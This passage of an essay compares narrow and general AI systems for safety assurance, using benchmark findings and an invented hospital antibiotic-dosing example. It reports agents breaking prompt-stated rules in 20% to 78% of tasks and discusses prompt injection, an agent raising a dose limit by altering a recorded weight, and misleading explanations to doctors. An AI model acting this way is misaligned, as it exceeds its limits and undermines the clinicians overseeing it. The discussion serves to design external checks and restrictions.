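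This is probably because the network can build on the simple skills. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the four small groups only needs to combine their four answers.

This shows that broad training is sometimes necessary in practice, but not how often. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars, for example, do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Comparing specialised and general models on the same hospital or aircraft task would be more informative.

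Some advocates of specialisation accept part of this argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI should specialise in useful tasks, but also that methods that scale with computing power tend to beat those built on expert knowledge of a field. A developer could apply both points by training a model broadly and then specialising it.

Broad knowledge also helps a model handle unexpected inputs. A general model may recognise the bicycle that the CIFAR-10 classifier had to mislabel, and may also point out that none of the ten labels fits. Nobody can guarantee that it will, but the classifier cannot do either, because it can only output one of those labels.

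A single agent also avoids some handovers between separate programs. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a reliable generalist agent can find information, act on it and check the result, which saves people from coordinating these steps. This breadth also makes safety harder, because prompt injection can reach more tools.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, recommends a narrow tool wherever one is viable, because its bounded task and measurable outputs make assurance feasible. But it expects that a narrow tool will often not be viable, because the training data do not exist, the task is too new or development costs too much.

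A final argument is that society can study a few general models more closely than thousands of small ones. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for dangerous behaviour, but a small maker of hospital software could hardly do the same for its own product. However, a flaw in a widely used model can affect every product built on it at once, much as one faulty software release affected Waymo's whole fleet.

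### How narrow systems fail

A narrow system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be dangerous. A program that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but it could also help a murderer choose one. Khlaaf separates safety from whether a system fulfils its purpose, because the purpose itself may harm others. Aguirre likewise compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is not inherently safe.

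Narrow systems can also fail inside their stated domain. The collisions Bak and Tran found all occurred at speeds within the range used to train the ACAS Xu networks. A written domain does not prevent this, because people can only list the variations they have thought of. Ryan and McDermid (2024) note in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that such descriptions are based on human understanding of variations and expected limitations. An engineer could list every permitted speed and angle without realising that the jump from −180 to 180 degrees might cause the network to make errors.

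Combining narrow systems creates further risks. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a network of expert agents from different suppliers. In one example, a hospital's agent, an insurer's agent and a scheduling agent on the patient's phone arrange a complex medical appointment with no central platform in charge.

Suppose the hospital's agent asks for the earliest scan, the insurer's agent approves only one clinic, and the scheduling agent moves a conflicting appointment. If that appointment was for dialysis, moving it could endanger the patient, even though each agent met its specification. Testing the agents separately would not reveal the problem, because none of their specifications includes a rule against missing dialysis.

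Bloomfield and Rushby explain that complex systems often fail because components that are all working correctly interact in unexpected ways. Their examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2008 banking collapse, though component faults contribute to some such failures. Drexler warns that connected services could start to behave like a single agent that nobody intended to build, and calls for more research on how to avoid this.

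Users apply narrow tools to inputs outside their intended range, and successful developers widen that range, as Waymo did when it added freeways. A tool can reject an out-of-range input only if it measures the relevant quantity. For example, a dose calculator for adults that takes weight but not age as input will calculate a dose for a heavy 12-year-old.

### Restricting a general agent

A developer who needs a general model's abilities can still try to narrow it, for example by removing unwanted knowledge after training, but knowledge is hard to separate. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of skills, then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one family. In many cases, a little extra training brought back part of the other family. In the example they present, they prevented this by adding a training step that concentrated the wanted skill in fewer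 neurons, but a large language model has far more skills to separate.

Restricting an agent's permissions is more reliable, provided its tools are narrow, because a single tool that runs any code can undo the restriction. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, distinguishes tools for one constrained purpose, such as transferring a particular cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, such as tools that control a web browser or run any code.

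*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) measured how many safety requirements such restrictions can enforce. It first reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks. Only 15% stated requirements precisely enough to verify, and all of those were for agents with a specific job. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests without defining "unsafe", and 61% stated no requirements.

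They then examined three benchmarks with written rules, including a medical one. Fixed checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and nearly all of these checks were simple, such as testing the values in a tool call before allowing it. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, and often more, possibly because a blocked agent gets clear feedback and can try something else.

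Better models also break fewer rules. On the customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. But a lower rate is not enough for a company that cannot tolerate even one leak of its patient database.

The remaining 26% of requirements depend on the model's judgement or on something the checks cannot enforce. These percentages exclude requirements that nobody wrote down. The impossibility theorems do not rule out certifying a narrow property of a general system, but they give no method for finding the right properties.

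### A hospital dosing assistant

Suppose a hospital wants help prescribing an antibiotic. The drug and figures are invented. The maximum daily dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to a total of 500 milligrams. Both limits are halved for patients with weak kidneys.

The hospital could use a narrow dose calculator, a small network that takes the patient's weight, kidney function and latest blood level of the drug, and returns a dose. Because the network has only three inputs, a verifier could probably prove that the dose stays within the limits for every adult from 40 to 150 kilograms. It might also prove that the dose never rises when kidney function falls and the other inputs stay the same.

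The proof does not establish that the inputs are correct. Suppose a nurse records a weight of 110 kilograms, but the scale was set to pounds. The patient weighs 50 kilograms, so the safe limit is 250 milligrams, but the calculator may recommend up to 500 milligrams without violating the proven property. The calculator also cannot determine whether the patient needs an antibiotic or is allergic to this one.

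A general agent that reads the whole record might notice that the patient weighed 50 kilograms last month, or find an allergy mentioned in an old letter. It could also adapt when a doctor explains an unusual case in plain words.

The hospital can only estimate how often the model gets such things right. Even if pharmacists reviewed 3,000 representative cases and found no serious errors, the resulting bound would be one in a thousand. At 200 prescriptions a day, that would still allow an average of one serious error every five days. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 41 years of prescriptions without a serious error. The hospital would also need new tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

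The hospital could restrict the same general agent to proposing orders and have a fixed program check each one. The program would accept an order only if the dose is within the limit for the patient's recorded weight and kidney function, the record lists no allergy to the drug, and a doctor has signed the order. The agent would have no tools for sending data outside the hospital. It would also have no tools for changing the record, because it could otherwise raise the dose limit by changing the patient's weight.

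These guarantees hold even if the agent misunderstands the case or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document, but they do not improve its judgement. An order for 50 milligrams passes the check, but may be too weak to cure the infection. The hospital could add a minimum dose, but no check on orders will catch one the agent failed to propose. The agent might also give a wrong explanation that persuades the doctor to sign.

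| What the hospital wants | Narrow calculator | General agent | Restricted general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose within the limit for the recorded weight and kidney function | Proof for every input in range | Estimate from tests | Guarantee from the checker |
| No order that conflicts with a recorded allergy | Outside its task | Estimate from tests | Guarantee from the checker |
| Detection of a plausible but wrong weight | None | Possible, no guarantee | Possible, no guarantee |
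| Right drug for the illness | Outside its task | Estimate from tests | Estimate from tests |
| No patient data sent outside | Guarantee if it has no network access | No guarantee | Guarantee if the restrictions cover every channel |
| Same assurance after a model update | New proof needed | New tests needed | Checker's guarantees remain, new tests needed for judgement |

The guarantees in the last column depend on a correct checker that sees every order, and also on the hospital's procedures. A doctor's signature, for example, adds little protection if the doctor is too busy to read what they sign. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a hazard analysis of a system that monitors prescription drugs with machine learning. The analysis found previously unrecognised hazards in how the technology interacted with people and institutions.

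The hospital could also let the calculator set the dose and have the general agent only review the record and raise objections. A proof would cover the dose limits, and the agent might still catch the weight recorded in pounds. The agent could no longer order a wrong dose, but it could cause delays. If it wrongly objected to 2% of the 200 daily prescriptions, pharmacists would have to resolve four false alarms a day while patients waited.
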